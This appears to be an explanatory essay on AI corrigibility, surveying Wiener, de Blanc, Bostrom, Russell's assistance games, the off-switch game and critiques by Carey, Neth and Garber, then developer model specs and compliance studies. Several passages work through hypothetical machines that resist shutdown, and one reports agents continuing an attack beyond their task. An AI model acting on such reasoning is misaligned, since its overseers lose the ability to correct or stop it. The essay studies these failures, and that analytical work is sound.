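People can correct a system only if they find out in time what it is doing. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, gave the example of a bottle factory in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The factory runs at maximum production, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

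Wiener argued against the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. After ten to twenty hours of practice, draughts programs of his day could already beat the people who wrote them. He expected similar programs to learn to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules of the game defined victory badly, a program might win on points while sacrificing the country.

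He compared this with old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a machine kills his son. The man would have asked for his son to be safe if he had known he needed to. Even then, the wish could have been granted through some other disaster, such as a fire that destroyed his house and brought him £200 in insurance. A friend trying to find him £200 would not need a list of such conditions, because a friend would already know most of them.

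### When the words stop fitting the world

A fully specified goal can also fail if the machine's model of the world changes. Suppose engineers in 1940 had built a machine to keep patients alive, and had defined "alive" as having a heartbeat. That definition worked until ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had died. Someone would then have had to decide what the goal was meant to achieve.

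*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines this problem for agents in general. An agent's ontology is its set of concepts for describing the world. If designers state a goal in one ontology and the agent later adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs a way to translate its goal into its new concepts.

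De Blanc's method matches each state in an agent's new model of the world with the states in the old model that behave most like it. He tested it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The corridor has four places in the agent's old model and five in its new one. A program compared what the agent would see in each place and where each step would take it. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the right-hand end of the new corridor with the right-hand end of the old one, as hoped, and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places.

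This is encouraging, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The corridor is also an easy case to judge, because anyone can see which end is the right one. If an agent arrived at a new understanding of fairness, people might disagree about whether it had translated the goal correctly.

An agent that rewrites itself might lose a concept. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that improves its score on a narrow measure by discarding distinctions that do not affect the score, such as whether a person consented. When people object that it acted without consent, it can only treat each complaint as noise or an isolated exception. The argument is mainly theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in systems in use.

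### The letter in the envelope

If people can't write the goal down correctly, they might instead build a machine that knows it has not yet been told the goal. Nick Bostrom gives a simple version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an agent the final goal of realising whatever the letter describes. The agent has not read the letter, so it has to weigh up what the letter might say:

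expected value of an action = Σ P(letter) × value of the action according to that letter,

where the sum covers every letter that the agent considers possible.

The agent might be 90 per cent sure that the goal in the letter is to make a garden and 10 per cent sure that it is to preserve the old house on the site. Demolishing the house is worth 10 if the goal is the garden and −200 if it is to preserve the house. The expected value of demolition is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the agent leaves the house alone and looks for more evidence, even though it thinks the garden is much more likely.

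The agent also has no reason to protect its current guess about what the letter says, because it gains from learning that the guess is wrong. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi, by contrast, has a reason to resist anyone who would change that goal. But this agent would resist someone who tried to swap the letter for another, because its goal refers to the original. The method makes an agent open to correction about what the letter says, but not about whether it should obey it.

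It also leaves open what the letter should contain. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper that cares about what Fred wants should give him box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

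In the box example, one missing fact is enough to tell what Fred would want. It is much harder to tell what he would want after a thousand years of thought. The answer might depend on what he read first, and the present Fred might be appalled by it. Nobody has turned the proposal into something a programmer could implement. An article on Arbital, a reference site on which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, calls it an informal suggestion that does not look easy to write down as an algorithm.

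Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley propose something more modest, which they call an assistance game. A person and a machine share a payoff, which is how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what that depends on. The machine has to learn this, partly by watching the person. For example, a machine that watches Alice make tea should learn that Alice wants tea, rather than adopt the goal of getting tea for itself.

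Watching has limits, however. Suppose the machine thinks it equally likely that Alice wants tea or coffee. She always boils the kettle for tea, but for coffee she uses the kettle half the time and an espresso machine the other half. If she boils the kettle, the chance that she wants tea is

0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a ceiling appears whenever every good way to pursue one goal is also a good way to pursue another. In an assistance game, though, Alice knows the machine is trying to learn from her, so she can take out the teapot first.

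### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this approach to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan, but it doesn't know whether the plan is good for the person it serves. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let that person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, so deferring to her is worth

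0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone and ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person will use it only when the plan is bad, so it needs no special desire to be obedient. It would have no such reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which could stop a good plan as easily as a bad one.

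People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*.

When *e* is 0.3, the same as the chance that the robot's plan is bad, this falls to 4 and asking no longer has an advantage. More generally, if the plan is good with probability *p* of at least one half, and the possible gain and loss are the same size, asking is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan should consult only someone who errs less than one time in a hundred.

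People would sometimes want a machine to ignore attempts to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the car can ignore the toddler only because its software classifies the passenger as someone who doesn't understand the journey, and it could classify an adult the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other patterns of human error.

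Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to ask but was less useful to its owner. The loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company selling such robots would therefore face pressure to make them more confident, especially if a rival's robots asked fewer questions.

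The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. In the example, asking gains only 3, so the robot should act without permission if waiting for an answer would lose more than that. The automated companies in Critch's story had the same problem, because their boards could not approve each decision without slowing the business down.

### A machine that has learnt enough

In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, MIRI made this its main objection to Russell's approach.

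Suppose a machine thinks that people want one of two very different futures, each equally likely, and it sees that its programmers are about to switch it off. It could build a compromise, which would achieve 40 per cent of what is possible whichever future they want. If they switch it off, they will achieve 60 per cent by themselves, so shutdown is better than the compromise. But it could keep itself running, study people until it knew which future they wanted, and then achieve 95 per cent. By its own estimate this is the best option, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now because of what it expects to learn later.

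Wiener had noticed a similar tension in slavery. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and completely obedient, and he thought that nobody could fully have both.

However, if the machine really would discover what people want, its resistance might do them little harm. Arbital accepts this, and says that if we knew how to give a machine initial guesses that would reliably lead it to people's true values, we would have solved most of the alignment problem. The objection is serious when the truth isn't among the guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is uncertain only about the colour, it has a reason to ask which colour people like but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

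*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error could have this effect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a bold plan worth 2 to half of the people it might serve and −50 to the other half. Each person knows which half they are in. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the machine's code makes it count the −50 as +54. The faulty machine then calculates that the bold plan is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, it carries out the bold plan whatever the person tells it.

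This happens in 5 per cent of cases and loses 50 each time, or 2.5 on average across all cases, which is more than the machine can ever gain for anyone. A shutdown button doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The machine is still uncertain about the person, but not about the thing it has got wrong, and the error that makes shutdown necessary also makes it judge shutdown to be a mistake.

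Carey then considers a machine whose code makes it stop on command, whatever it concludes. The person can order the safe plan and press the button if the machine chooses the bold one. This yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. It fails if the machine can find a route to the bold plan that avoids the button. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down doesn't work either, because a machine that works correctly would then shut down too. If the reward is exactly what the machine would have received by carrying on after reaching the button, even a small penalty for avoiding the button is enough to deter it, but it will still avoid the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

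Errors can also arise in the human's answers. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines a digital assistant called Rob that is 90 per cent sure Alice would like a certain hotel. Rob treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely for the booking's worth to her. Booking at once is therefore worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5, because she would say yes 90 per cent of the time and those bookings would be worth 45 on average. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. They might mislead because the telephone line is bad, or because she is lying to Rob or to herself.

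Rob could listen to her and then decide, but that isn't deferring. If 2 per cent of her answers were misleading, Rob would book the hotel whichever answer she gave. Neth also questions whether a machine would always choose to listen. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome might refuse information because the information could be misleading.

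Neth's argument refutes the guarantee, but the 1.2 per cent figure makes deference look more fragile than it is in cases that matter. The figure is low because a bad booking is worth −10 at worst. Suppose instead that a robot is 99 per cent sure its plan is worth 10, but the plan is worth −500 if the robot is wrong. Asking is then the best choice until the person errs about a third of the time. A large possible harm is a strong reason to ask, provided the machine's estimates include it. The machine in Neth's example, which stops climate change and permanently turns the sky orange, would be dangerous mainly if its estimates left out the possibility that people might mind.

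A machine may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that writes a program to delete files. Alice, as we may call its user, knows whether her computer runs an old or a new system. The assistant knows only which system its program suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
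|---|---|---|
| Alice has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Alice has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and Alice can't tell which program it has written, she should approve only if she has the new system, for an average result of (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Even though Alice is perfectly rational, the assistant does better to run old-system programs without asking, since at worst they fail harmlessly, and to ask about the others. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which program it had written, she would approve only the right ones, and always asking would average (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that adding a limited amount of communication can sometimes make an assistant defer less, so it isn't always safer.

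A machine in one of these games chooses its actions to achieve a goal defined as whatever a person wants, but it represents that goal only as a range of possibilities. People can correct the machine easily as long as that range includes the true goal and the machine gives more weight to their judgment than to its own. Otherwise, they need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its estimates.

### Whose preferences?

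The off-switch game has only one person in it. A machine that served one person perfectly could still harm everyone else, like the scheduling assistant that kept reserving meeting rooms for its manager. If it serves several people, it needs a rule for combining what they want, and a vote may not supply one. Suppose three people rank three plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
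| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A machine that defers to the majority will therefore abandon any plan if somebody asks it to compare that plan with the one most of them prefer to it. It could instead add up how much each person would gain, but then it would have to compare the strength of their wishes, and each of them would have a reason to exaggerate.

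Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine would consider everybody's extrapolated wishes but act only where they agree. How much it would do depends on whether people would agree more if they were better informed, which nobody knows. *Personal Universes* (2019) proposes avoiding the need for agreement by giving each person their own simulated world. This would resolve disagreements about what weather to have, but not disagreements about cruelty, because some people want nobody to be cruel in any world.

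A system's designers usually decide whom it serves. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* observes that the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, one of Wiener's favourites, takes the designer's point of view. The essay retells the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop that she can't afford to replace. Intruders take it over and record her through its camera. Computer security grew up around armies and large organisations, which could pay for complicated protection, and did little for users like her. No machine in this story escaped its makers' control, but its makers had other users in mind.

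In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic was already using. But a sample of Americans doesn't represent users in other countries, and Anthropic chose what to do with the answers.

### What developers write down

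The companies that build language models now publish long statements of how they want the models to behave. These statements may resemble wishes, but unlike Wiener's magic, a language model has learnt from a vast amount of human writing, so it can usually tell that someone who wants £200 doesn't want to lose a son to get it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks the parties whose preferences count. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. If a furniture shop tells its chatbot to discuss only furniture, for example, a customer can't overrule the shop but can still ask for shorter answers. OpenAI tells the model to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. In versions since 2025, it has also told the model not to treat avoiding shutdown as a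 goal.

Anthropic gives more of its reasons in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating judgment to setting rules, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. But for now it asks Claude to put human oversight of AI above even its other ethical judgments. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie or use sabotage to stop people from correcting it. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and may have given Claude bad values without Claude knowing.

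This addresses Carey's objection better than uncertainty alone does. A model in the off-switch game defers because it calculates that the person probably knows better, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction even when Claude is confident that the person is wrong. But Anthropic has to instill this priority through training rather than write it in code, and Claude may learn to pursue something other than what training rewards. If training goes wrong, it may damage this priority along with the rest of what Claude learns.

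Tests show that models don't always follow the documents. In "SpecEval" (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' models as judges. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The real gaps could be larger, because a model judging another from the same developer may share that developer's blind spots.

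Some failures come from the documents. In "Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced a choice between two reasonable principles, such as being fair to customers and helping a business earn more. Twelve leading models disagreed strongly in more than 70,000 of these scenarios. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break the Model Spec when they disagreed with one another. The models used as judges often disagreed about what the document required, so some of these cases probably reflected ambiguity in the document rather than disobedience. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old.

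A model may also describe its values differently from how it acts. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same conflicts of values as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two. This is a reason to distrust questionnaires, although the study didn't test any company's document. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could say that the attack went beyond their task, but most of them carried on. To find out whether a model accepts correction, its developers therefore have to interrupt it with clear instructions while it still has work to finish.
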